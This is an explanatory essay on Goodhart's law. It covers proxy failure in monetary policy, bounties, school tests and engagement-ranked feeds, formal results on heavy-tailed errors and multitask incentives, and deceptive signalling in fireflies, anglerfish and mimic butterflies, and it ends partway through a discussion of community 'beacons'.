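# Goodhart's law in institutions and online platforms: what happens when a proxy is optimised in place of the goal

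## What does it mean for a proxy to fail?

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to school tests, hospital statistics, citation counts and the ranking of posts on social media. Each of these cases has a goal, the outcome somebody wants, and a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the goal because the goal is hard to observe. A proxy fails when optimising it causes it to diverge from the goal, often only partly.

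### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi was trying to keep bubonic plague out of the city. Researchers had recently traced the disease to rat fleas, and brown rats had colonised the new sewers under the French quarter and were climbing into the villas' toilets. The government first hired Vietnamese catchers to go into the sewers. Michael Vann, the historian who found the kill records in a French archive, told the radio programme Freakonomics that the catchers killed 20,114 rats on 12 June alone and were still not noticeably reducing the population. The government then offered the public a cent per rat, payable on delivery of the tail.

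Thousands of tails came in. Some months later a health official found a rat farm in a village just outside the city limits. Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that people were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so that they could breed, and that smugglers were bringing in rodents from all over the surrounding region of Tonkin. His accounts vary a little in the order of events, and he regards the official figures, including the daily kill counts, as guesswork. He does not say in either interview that the breeders released their rats when the payments stopped, although the story often ends that way. In the Freakonomics episode, that ending belongs to another anecdote, about a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi.

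*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) sets out terms that the Hanoi case illustrates. The regulator is the party that rewards or selects, here the colonial government. Its goal was a smaller rat population, itself a stand-in for less plague. The agents are the people or things the regulator rewards or selects, here the residents of Hanoi and its outskirts. The proxy was the number of tails they handed in. The payment of a cent per tail was a form of optimisation pressure, the field's term for any process that rewards, selects or promotes whatever scores higher on the proxy. Farming rats was gaming, which means raising one's score by means that do not serve the goal.

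### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart ran into the problem while working at the Bank of England. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for a quantity that moved with it and was easier to control. The stock of money was the obvious candidate. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank asked him to estimate a demand-for-money function for Britain, an equation that predicts from incomes and interest rates how much money people and firms will want to hold. By 1970 he had one that fitted well, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader total, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this as one argument for scrapping its direct controls on bank lending in 1971. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could control the money stock through interest rates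 alone.

The £M3 equation broke down within a couple of years. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they bid so hard that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation predicted from incomes and interest rates. The equation for M1, which the Bank had not made its main measure, held up. Goodhart observed that money equations were performing poorly in most developed countries, but the worst breakdown was almost always in the equation for the central bank's preferred measure of money.

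Goodhart made this point in a joking footnote for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's repost of his own short history of the phrase, gives the usual wording: a statistical regularity that economists have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He admits that he had no deeper analysis behind it, and an oil shock and a property boom and bust made economic equations unreliable in general in the early 1970s. Still, the comparison between chosen and unchosen measures is some evidence for the law. Central banks had picked the measure with the steadiest record, and any part of that record due to luck would not last. But losing that luck should bring the chosen measure back to the level of the others, not below it.

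A proxy can also fail by looking bad while its goal is being met, as happened later in Britain. In 1980 the Thatcher government made a target for £M3 the centrepiece of its plan against inflation. That summer it also removed the "corset", a limit on the growth of interest-bearing deposits that banks had learned to avoid by diverting business elsewhere. The diverted business returned to the banks' books, and £M3 rose by nearly 5 per cent in a month. £M3 kept growing fast in the early 1980s while inflation, as Goodhart recalls, fell at about the rate the government had wanted, though it took a short, sharp recession.

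The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar law in the same decade through his work on evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1979), he argued that the more a quantitative social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. School testing is the usual example. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." in a 1997 essay on audit in British universities.

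The three wordings describe different kinds of failure. In Goodhart's, the relationship between two quantities breaks down, though neither figure need be false. Broad money did grow in 1973, but the Bank could no longer infer from it what it once had about incomes and prices. Campbell adds damage to the activity behind the indicator, as when weeks of test drill push out teaching. Strathern's version mentions only the measure, which is why it has spread so easily. It is also the most absolute. Goodhart wrote "tend" and Campbell wrote in degrees, whereas Strathern treats a measure as either a target or not, and either good or not. (Goodhart later remembered his own wording as more absolute too. In his 1997 memoir he recalls saying simply that the regularity "will collapse".) The graded reading is safer, since most of the cases researchers have studied show only partial divergence.

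The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy are a poor guide to the new one. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is related to Goodhart's law but more formal. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the critique and is a little wider, because it also covers how the authority behaves. An authority that has set a target wants to show that it has met it, so it may adjust its own conduct to do so, or ignore manipulation it sees among the people it regulates.

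### Imperfect from the start, or worse under pressure

A proxy can be poor before anyone optimises it. The number of rats killed in Hanoi was always a doubtful guide to the number still alive. According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, a single pair can produce 35 to 70 offspring a year, so the sewers could still have been full after a day in which catchers honestly killed 20,000 rats. The payment created a separate gap between the count and the goal by leading people to farm rats for their tails.

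The distinction affects how easily officials can correct the count. If one tail in ten came from outside the city whatever the government did, they could subtract a tenth from the total. But when the share of outside tails depends on how much the government pays and how long people have had to organise, no fixed correction will work, and officials can't use last year's figures to estimate this year's error.

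John and colleagues give three reasons why regulators end up with imperfect proxies. First, regulators cannot observe most goals directly. In Hanoi, for example, nobody could keep a running count of the rats, and even a perfect count would not have shown whom to pay. Second, regulators cannot foresee every consequence of what they reward. Third, they have to choose between options, and choosing consistently pushes them towards ranking everything on a single scale. Any regulator would face these limits, so a better indicator may narrow the gap between proxy and goal but is unlikely to close it.

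John and colleagues argue that an imperfect proxy gets worse when two conditions are met. The first is feedback that has consequences for the agents, and many writers hold that higher stakes bring stronger pressure. The second is a system complex enough to offer several routes to the proxy, some of which bypass the goal. In Hanoi, killing a sewer rat and handing in its tail served both the proxy and the goal. Blocking the pipes would have served the goal but earned nothing. Breeding rats, or cutting off their tails and letting them go, earned a cent per tail and did harm. The government meant its bounty to encourage people to kill sewer rats, but effort drifts towards whichever route yields the most tails for the least trouble. John and colleagues observe that the routes that raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had already identified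 four kinds of failure in the link between proxy and goal.

### Pressure, divergence and what holds it back

John and colleagues condense their argument into three propositions:

- A regulator with a goal will typically use a proxy, or a set of them, to pursue it.
- Using the proxy to reward or select creates a pressure towards divergence between proxy and goal.
- Proxy and goal diverge when nothing in the system counterbalances or constrains that pressure.

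The last of these is the most interesting because it allows for proxies that keep working. Sometimes the causal link between proxy and goal is so tight that nobody can fake the proxy, as biologists assume for certain signals between animals. Sometimes everyone's score inflates at once, as with school grades, and the ranking stays informative although the numbers have lost their old meaning. A regulator may also tolerate a lot of noise. Regulators may face selection themselves, since a firm that rewards its staff for the wrong thing can lose out to a competitor. John and colleagues expect failure to persist longest where regulators face little such selection, as in some public institutions.

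The propositions have a weakness as a theory, because they fit almost any outcome unless one can name the constraint beforehand and say how strong it is. Divergence between a proxy and its goal can always be put down to strong pressure, and a lack of divergence to some constraint. The claim that more complex systems diverge more is easier to disprove, and therefore more useful, but John and colleagues say it has yet to be rigorously tested. How general the pattern is remains in dispute.

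None of the propositions involves cheating, and a bounty on wild pigs at Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, shows how a proxy can fail without it. From 2007 the post paid $40 a tail. Robert Holtfreter, the researcher who monitored the scheme, estimated that there were around 1,000 pigs when it began. A year and a half later, hunters had reported killing more than that, yet the density of pigs had gone up. Some of the tails were probably fraudulent; a local meat processor told Freakonomics that callers had asked for his spare ones. But the post also let hunters put out bins of canteen leftovers as bait. A party might shoot three or four pigs and leave another fifteen well fed and better able to breed. A hunter could therefore follow every rule and still help to increase both the number of tails and the number of pigs. The end of a drought also helped the pigs, but that part of the increase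 is not proxy failure, since it would have happened without the bounty.

Agents need not have minds. When a regulator selects among variants by a proxy, those that score well spread whether or not anyone designed them to do so, and random variation will eventually produce some that score well but do nothing for the goal. John and colleagues include social media among their examples, with videos and other content as the agents.

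### Engagement as a proxy

Engagement is recorded user behaviour: clicks, likes, replies, shares, time spent. A platform that uses engagement ranking orders each person's feed by the engagement it predicts for each post. When someone opens the app, the system gathers some hundreds or thousands of candidate posts, from accounts the person follows and often from others. A statistical model trained on past behaviour then estimates, for each post, the probability that this person will take each kind of action. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest totals at the top. In its simplest form:

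score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.20. Another post, with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply, scores 0.35 and ranks higher, though it is half as likely to get a like. People's responses to the posts they see then become training data for the next round of predictions. A chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, needs no weights or predictions, and many experiments use it as the comparison.

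In the terms of the Hanoi case, the company is the regulator, the posts and the people who write them are the agents, and predicted engagement is the proxy. The goal is harder to identify. John and colleagues suggest "entertainment", but only as an example. Other candidates include users' satisfaction with what they see, their longer-term welfare, the public good, and the company's profit. The same proxy can serve one of these goals and fail another. An extra hour of videos at midnight sells advertisements, and the viewer may enjoy it but still be worse off the next day. A false rumour can please everyone who shares it and harm people who never use the app.

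Some economists would not accept even the midnight case as a failure. John and colleagues cite Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued in 1988 that an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's preferences. Applied to feeds, this view would mean that people want whatever they click on, so engagement could not, by definition, fail as a measure of their satisfaction. John and colleagues reject that step, arguing that what people do can differ from what they want on reflection. Even on Becker and Murphy's view, however, engagement would still fail to account for the rumour's victims, because it does not measure their preferences.

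## How does pressure on a proxy break its link to the goal?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts proxy failures into four kinds by what breaks the link between proxy and goal. Regressional failure comes from chance error in the proxy. Extremal failure comes from pushing scores outside the range in which anyone had checked them against the goal. In causal failure, the regulator's action changes the relationship between proxy and goal, and in adversarial failure, somebody with different aims changes it. These kinds often occur together.

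In the simplest setting, the only actor is a regulator who cannot see the goal and therefore keeps everything that scores above a threshold on the proxy. Examples are a university that admits applicants on their exam marks and a feed that shows the twenty posts with the highest predicted engagement. The regulator chooses among the applicants or posts but does not alter them, and this selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal failure.

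### Regressional failure

An inexact proxy reflects both the goal and error, so selecting for high scores selects for both. Suppose each post on a platform has a quality V, but the platform can measure only a score U = V + N, where N is noise. V and N are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The platform promotes the top 1 per cent of posts by U.

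The promoted posts average about 3.77 on U. Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so half of that figure is quality and half is luck, and the posts average only 1.88 on V. If the platform could have observed V and picked the top 1 per cent directly, they would have averaged 2.67. Selecting on U is still much better than picking posts at random, which would give an average of 0. Stricter selection raises quality further. The top 0.01 per cent by U average about 2.80 on V, and at every level of U an extra point corresponds, on average, to half a point of quality.

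The correlation does weaken among the promoted posts. U and V correlate at 0.71 across all posts, but only at about 0.30 within the top 1 per cent, because the promoted posts have similar scores and most of the remaining differences in their quality are unrelated to the score. An analyst who studied only the promoted posts could easily conclude that the score had stopped working, even though its relationship to quality across all posts had not changed.

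Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four failures because it affects every measure that does not match the goal exactly.

### Extremal failure

A regulator usually learns how a proxy relates to a goal from ordinary cases, then optimises the proxy until cases fall outside that familiar range. The link between proxy and goal can then break in two ways. The regulator may have used a simplified rule whose errors were small within the range but grow outside it. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, even though the regulator understood it correctly up to that point.

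Suppose a video platform surveys people who watch for between ten minutes and an hour a day, and finds that those who watch more are more satisfied. It fits a straight line to the answers and tunes its ranking to increase viewing time. Suppose also that satisfaction levels off at ninety minutes and falls after three hours, when viewing starts to cut into sleep. The survey could not have shown this, because no one in it watched for that long, and surveying more people with the same viewing times would not help. The new ranking leads some people to watch for so long that the line no longer predicts their satisfaction.

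A simulation in El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, shows how abrupt such a failure can be. Each item of content is a number, and a simulated user has an underlying taste for items near 0.2, but each item they see pulls their current taste towards what they have already been shown. After each item, the user says whether they want the next one to be higher or lower, and the recommender adjusts. The developers choose only the size of these adjustments, testing 100,000 settings on a model of the user that underestimates how fast tastes drift.

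Across all the settings, test scores correlate at 0.8 with the satisfaction of the user the recommender actually serves. The setting that did best in the test scored 61,099 there but only 986 with that user, while another setting would have scored 56,539 with the same user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that a good correlation across all the options is a poor guide to how the top-scoring option will perform.

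### Causal failure

A regulator who intervenes, rather than just choosing among existing options, can change the relationship that made the proxy useful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. Building enough windmills in one area alters the wind, so the model no longer holds. This can happen even if there is no noise and the model was accurate before the windmills were built.

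In their school example, the results of two tests correlate, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. A teacher then trains the whole class in test technique. Scores may rise on both tests, but pupils now differ less in technique. Any remaining correlation has to come from other causes, so each test is likely to predict the other less well. The training need not leave pupils worse off, but the scores become less informative, which matters if the school keeps interpreting them as it did before.

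The regulator can also intervene on the proxy itself. For example, a teacher who changes the marks in the register raises the marks without changing what students learn. Or the regulator can act on a link in the causal chain between the goal and the proxy, which raises the score without affecting the goal.

### Adversarial failure

Other people also respond to a proxy, and they have their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an adversarial case, which they associate with Campbell's law, in which an agent knows what the regulator will select for and makes sure that whatever serves the agent scores well. Suppose a platform ranks videos by clicks, and a shocked face on the thumbnail draws clicks whatever the video contains. A publisher who wants advertising revenue puts shocked faces on the videos that carry the most advertisements. When the platform promotes the most-clicked videos, it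 now promotes those advertisements too, although thumbnails and advertisements had no connection until the publisher created one. Predators, who optimise a trusted signal without caring what it stands for, are adversarial in this sense.

In the other situation, which they call the cobra effect, the regulator creates the conflict by offering a reward. Nobody in Hanoi had any use for rats' tails until the government paid for them. The agents then increase the proxy in a way the regulator had not considered, such as by breeding rats.

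Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on who acts, so the same act can be either. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. This is adversarial failure because others were using the scores to rate her, but if she had been the regulator, it would have been causal failure by manipulation of the proxy. The scores become uninformative in the same way in both cases, but a regulator can more easily stop misleading itself than stop someone else from misleading it.

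### Why the tails matter

The reassuring result for regressional failure depends on the assumption that the noise is normal. Very large values are so rare in a normal distribution that a post scoring 8 on U is far more likely to have about 4 points of quality and 4 of luck than 8 points of luck alone. In a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a very large total usually comes from one very large component. If the error has the heavier tail, that component is usually error.

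A cruder example shows the same effect. Suppose the quality of posts is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the score equals quality for 999 posts in every thousand. A glitch adds 100 points to the remaining post, whatever its quality. The top 10 per cent by score then average about 9.5 on quality. The top 0.1 per cent are all glitched posts and average 5, the same as posts picked at random, so the stricter selection loses the entire gain.

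*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) and a paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang all treat the proxy as the goal plus an error. They prove results about how the average value of the goal, among everything whose proxy score passes a threshold, behaves as the threshold rises.

| Error | Goal | Average goal as selection hardens | Proved by |
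|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, possibly correlated with the goal | Normal, and more variable than the error | Rises without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Independent, with a tail thinner than any exponential | No upper limit | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Independent, exponential | Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Rises, then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Independent, with a tail sufficiently heavier than the goal's | Any with a finite average | Returns to the unselected average | Kwa and colleagues |
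| Dependent, with the heaviest tail where the goal is worst | No lower limit | Can fall without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Dependent, heavy-tailed, with large errors where the goal is low | Exponential, with a minimum of 0 | Can fall to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

The conditions for a return to the average are fairly exact. Write X for the error and V for the goal. They must be independent, and V must have a finite average. X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail: the sum of two independent draws exceeds a very high value about twice as often as a single draw does. Finally, V's tail must be thinner than X's by a wide enough margin that, for some p greater than 1, the ratio

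t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t)

shrinks to zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues were writing about the training of language models, but this theorem applies to any selection by threshold. So does its counterpart for thin-tailed errors, which requires P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) to shrink to zero.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang looked more closely at what happens before the limit. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors that follow a power law, the average goal first climbs and then drops sharply. During the drop, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to clear the same threshold, and under a power law larger errors also tend to overshoot by more. If the density of the error falls as x^−β, a candidate with goal g who clears a high threshold m has an expected score of

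m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

With β = 4 and a threshold of 3, the worst candidates who get through average 4.5 and the best average 4.

Their rule of thumb for errors of this sort is that if proxy and goal have an overall correlation of ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That threshold is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule applies when the goal has an upper limit. If the goal also follows a power law, the threshold can be much smaller, and in one of their examples it is about one in four million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, so harder selection makes the proxy more reliable.

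They could not prove what happens with log-normal errors, which are heavy-tailed but less so than a power law. Their computations suggest that the average goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. If the goal is bounded, any second rise must be temporary, because log-normal errors then meet the conditions for an eventual return to the average.

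A return to the average leaves the regulator worse off than milder selection would, but no worse off than choosing at random. The regulator can do worse than random only if the error depends on the goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so routine checks for bias would not detect the problem. Only the error's tail varies, and it is thickest where the goal is worst. The highest scores therefore come increasingly from disastrous options. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that dependence can also reverse the tail's usual effect. In their example, the goal falls to its minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter.

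Dependence can also undo the good news about thin tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a standard normal goal with normal errors that affect only middling cases, those within one standard deviation of the average. Outside that band the proxy is exact. That sounds like an improvement on a proxy with errors everywhere, but it is worse, because nearly all the top scores now belong to middling cases with lucky errors. (The paper gives the limit of the average goal as 0. It should be 1, the top of the band, since a better middling case needs less luck. Either way the gain stops, whereas with the same errors everywhere it would continue indefinitely.)

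Researchers have not settled on terms for these effects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" when the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, which can happen even if the goal only falls back to its average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "strong" only when the goal is driven to its minimum. They call it "benign" when the correlation fades but the goal keeps rising, as happens with normally distributed noise.

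These results are all theorems about assumed distributions. Whether the errors in a particular institution's proxy have heavy tails is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because measuring the error requires measuring the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops, in which a system changes the people it measures, tend to produce heavy tails, but they call this part of their discussion speculative. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue in the context of AI that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

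### Misdirected effort

The theorems on tails apply when the options are fixed in advance. In most institutions, though, people decide what to produce after they learn what earns a reward, so even a proxy without noise can fail.

A hypothetical creator has ten hours to divide between quality and bait, such as misleading titles. An hour on quality adds 1 click and 1 unit of value to users, while an hour on bait adds 2 clicks and removes 1 unit of value. Ten hours of quality produce 10 clicks and 10 units of value. If the platform rewards clicks, bait earns twice as much per hour, so the creator switches to it completely and produces 20 clicks and a value of minus 10. Each hour moved from quality to bait adds one click and removes two units of value, so the total value to users falls to zero once five hours have moved.

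Clicks could have looked like a perfect proxy before creators turned to bait. If every creator worked only on quality and they differed only in hours worked, clicks would always equal value, and an analyst would find a correlation of exactly 1. The analyst could learn nothing about bait from that correlation, because nobody was yet producing any. Real creators may care about their work or their reputation, and audiences can learn to avoid bait, so creators will seldom switch entirely from quality to bait. Models of creators competing for clicks build on the same choice between the two.

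The standard economic treatment is the multitask model of Holmstrom and Milgrom. An employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer benefits from all of them but can measure only some, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. In earlier models, a bonus made people work harder but exposed them to risk. With several tasks, a bonus also draws effort away from the tasks the employer can't measure.

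Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, where the tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or higher-order thinking. The best bonus for basic skills is then proportional to

value of an extra hour on basics − (value of an extra hour on thinking skills × hours of thinking skills it displaces)

The full formula divides this by a term that grows with the noise in the test and the teacher's dislike of risk. Suppose an hour on basics is worth 3 and displaces half an hour of work on thinking skills. If an hour on thinking skills is worth 4, the result is 3 − 2 = 1, and some bonus is justified. If it is worth 8, the result is 3 − 4 = −1, and the school should pay no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. Where the two kinds of teaching support each other, work on basics adds to work on thinking skills, so the displaced hours are negative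 and the case for a bonus is stronger.

The same paper gives a formal result about a homeowner who hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not care or attention to detail. The job is worthless if the contractor gives no attention to the unmeasured part, and the contractor finds an hour on either part equally demanding. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all their attention into punctuality, so the best contract pays a fixed price. This holds even if the contractor does not mind risk. The result assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, within that amount, will divide their time as the employer asks.

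Holmstrom and Milgrom point to patterns in business that fit the model. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of similar company-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The franchisee owns the store's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might run it down. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff, rather than independent representatives on commission, was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. Other theories might also explain these correlations, but the earlier models had trouble accounting for fixed wages at all.

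The economist George Baker showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) that when an agent's pay depends on something other than the employer's objective, the contract generally will not produce the best possible result, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by their risk and distortion. Risk is the extent to which a measure moves for reasons outside the agent's control, and distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the objective. In the example of the creator, the click count carries no risk but is badly distorted. A more precise count would not help, though greater precision is often the first remedy institutions try.

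### Objections to the four kinds

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that regressional failure is not what Goodhart's law is about. If taller people are on average better at basketball, choosing players by height will miss the best player, but height is no worse a measure than it was before. The critic would reserve the term for failures beyond the inevitable error of an imperfect correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what the original laws described.

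For normal noise the critic seems to be right. In the example of the promoted posts, each extra point on the score corresponded to half a point of quality at every level. But the theorems on independent errors use the same basic model, a goal plus unrelated noise, and show that the score stops being a good measure at the top when the noise has a heavy enough tail. It is therefore more accurate to call regressional error Goodhart's law when the tail is that heavy, and ordinary disappointment otherwise.

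The critic's other main objection is that the adversarial class is too broad. It groups a creator who follows a badly designed incentive with an executive who falsifies the accounts to collect a bonus. The critic suggests splitting the class by how the incentive goes wrong. In some cases the highest reward goes to behaviour the regulator never wanted. In others it goes to the behaviour the regulator wants, but the incentives along the way are faulty, as when a jump in the tax rate at a certain income gives people just below it a reason not to earn more. A further group covers agents who corrupt the information that reaches the regulator.

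Manheim agreed in a reply under the post that the adversarial class was less clear than the others and needed more work. He had since written a separate paper on cases with several agents. He thinks each of these cases is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination, and that not all of them involve a principal and an agent. For example, people who overuse a shared resource may have no regulator above them.

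Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, classifies failures by the regulator's mistake rather than by the four kinds. The regulator may be wrong about what causes what (structure), the strength or shape of an effect (function), or the role of chance (randomness). An agency that expects accidents to be moderately severe, when a few are catastrophic, is wrong about randomness. Mateusz gets nine types by combining these mistakes with three reasons for them: the regulator learned something false, learned something true that later went out of date, or learned something true that its own intervention then made false.

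This scheme is tidier because it defines every type in the same terms, and it focuses on what the regulator would have needed to know. Its drawback for institutions and platforms is that it has no separate category for adversaries. A rule can fail because the weather changed or because spammers worked out how to beat it. The scheme can count both as cases of outdated knowledge, even though only the spammers will respond to the next rule.

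It also implies that every failure comes from ignorance or too little computing power. But the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model foresees exactly how a bonus would distort the work, pays a fixed wage for that reason, and still gets a worse result than if all the tasks were measurable.

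## How do predators exploit a signal that others trust?

Adversarial failure often starts when a predator fakes a signal that others have good reason to trust. Animals also exploit one another this way, and biologists have counted how often the trick succeeds for some species.

### Lures, mating flashes and warning colours

Most female deep-sea anglerfish have a lure above their heads that holds glowing bacteria. In the standard account, which *Histocompatibility and Reproduction* follows, the light draws prey within reach of the mouth. *The microbiome of deep-sea fish reveals new microbial species* reports that free-living luminous bacteria tend to live on drifting particles of organic matter, so for prey, a glow in dark water is often a sign of food. These bacteria also benefit from being eaten, because they survive digestion and use the animal's gut to grow and spread, according to *Bacterial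 bioluminescence as a lure for marine zooplankton and fish* (2012).

An anglerfish would benefit from showing the light without the food. However, *Diverse deep-sea anglerfishes share a genetically reduced luminous symbiont* (Baker, Freed and colleagues, 2019) notes that nobody has observed exactly what the lure does. Biologists have proposed that it attracts prey, confuses predators or signals to mates. This famous example of a predatory signal is therefore still an inference, though a plausible one.

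The evidence is much better for *Photuris* fireflies. In many firefly species the male flashes as he flies, and a perched female of his own species answers with a glow, which he takes as the sign of a receptive mate. Females of several *Photuris* species imitate the answers of other species, then try to catch and eat the males that approach. The females gain food, and also defensive chemicals they cannot make themselves.

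Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, watched *Photuris lugubris* females hunt males of another species, *Photinus palaciosi*, in a Mexican forest. Only 9 of their 92 observations ended in a capture, always on the female's first attack of the night, although some females attacked up to six times. Many males stayed in the air within a metre of the female and exchanged signals for several minutes without coming closer, whereas they fly directly to females of their own species. Females that exchanged more signals drew more males to within 5 centimetres, but those with more males close by were no more likely to catch one. Success varies a lot with the prey; James Lloyd had earlier recorded capture rates from 4 to 54 per cent for one *Photuris* species hunting four others.

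Some harmless butterflies copy the colours of toxic ones, which biologists call Batesian mimicry. *Experimental field tests of Batesian mimicry in the swallowtail butterfly Papilio polytes* explains that a bird that has tried a distasteful species afterwards avoids both that species and any harmless one that resembles it. Here the predator is deceived, and the mimic gains safety instead of food.

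### Why mimicry pays less as it spreads

A warning pattern protects a butterfly only while birds have reason to avoid it. Suppose a bird gains 1 unit from eating a harmless butterfly and loses 3 from eating a toxic one. If a share p of the butterflies with the pattern are mimics, the average value of an attack is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

On average, attacking benefits a bird only when mimics make up more than three quarters of the butterflies with that pattern. Real birds have to learn the odds by tasting the butterflies, so protection starts to weaken before mimics reach that share, as more birds happen to eat a mimic first. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* describes the general rule that mimicry becomes less effective as mimics become more frequent relative to the species they copy.

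This may explain why only some members of certain species are mimics. In the swallowtail *Papilio polytes*, only some females are mimics, and *Evidence for frequency‐dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes* reports support for this explanation from several islands in southern Japan.

Deceptive signals also harm honest signallers. *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis* describes lizards that had learned to avoid a well-defended ant but went back to eating it after they ate harmless mimics from a neighbouring bowl.

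How quickly the protection wears off depends on what else there is to eat. If the bird in the example could gain 0.5 by spending the same time on other prey, attacking would be worthwhile only once the share of mimics passed 87.5 per cent. A simulation in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* also suggests that mimics may dilute the protection much less when other prey is plentiful.

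A male firefly that ignored every answering glow would be safe from the lures of *Photuris* but would never mate. He does best to keep responding, with some caution, as long as enough of the glows come from real females. False signals can therefore persist even when their victims know, or behave as if they know, that some signals are false.

### How newcomers change a beacon

Benjamin Ross Hoffman's blog post *On the construction of beacons* (2017) applies the anglerfish analogy to human communities. Hoffman uses "beacon" to mean a public signal that draws people towards something of value. He took the underlying story from David Chapman's *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution*, an essay about how subcultures grow and die.

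In Chapman's account, a few creators invent something new, such as a musical genre or a political theory, and fanatics support them with time, money and organisation. He calls both groups geeks because they are fascinated by details that most people do not care about. If outsiders can enjoy the new thing without mastering the details, "mops" (members of the public) come to have a good time. They bring money and numbers, but they prefer whatever most resembles things that are already popular, and some creators give them that. Chapman guesses that a subculture does best with about six mops to each geek and becomes unworkable above about ten. The crowd then attracts people he calls sociopaths, using the word informally. They dress and talk like the creators, but more smoothly, and work out how to charge the public more. When the novelty wears off, they take what is left and move on.

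Hoffman also describes how the signal changes. Geeks publish something they find valuable, and they are strict about its content because they want to exchange accurate information. At first this signal attracts mostly people who can judge the content. Once enough of them contribute, outsiders who cannot judge it can still see that something worthwhile is going on. These outsiders join, and they trust other contributors largely because the geeks seem to accept them.

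The outsiders' attention, money and volunteer hours attract newcomers who want those resources and have no interest in the subject. To pass as contributors, the newcomers imitate the existing beacon or suggest refinements to it. They try variations and keep the ones that bring in more people. Hoffman gives three reasons why geeks lose influence as a result:

- Outsiders are less sensitive to fine details, so a random change is more likely to attract more outsiders than more geeks.
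- A larger audience attracts more newcomers of the same kind.
- Many changes that outsiders like, or do not notice, look to geeks like errors, and these put off geeks who have not yet joined.

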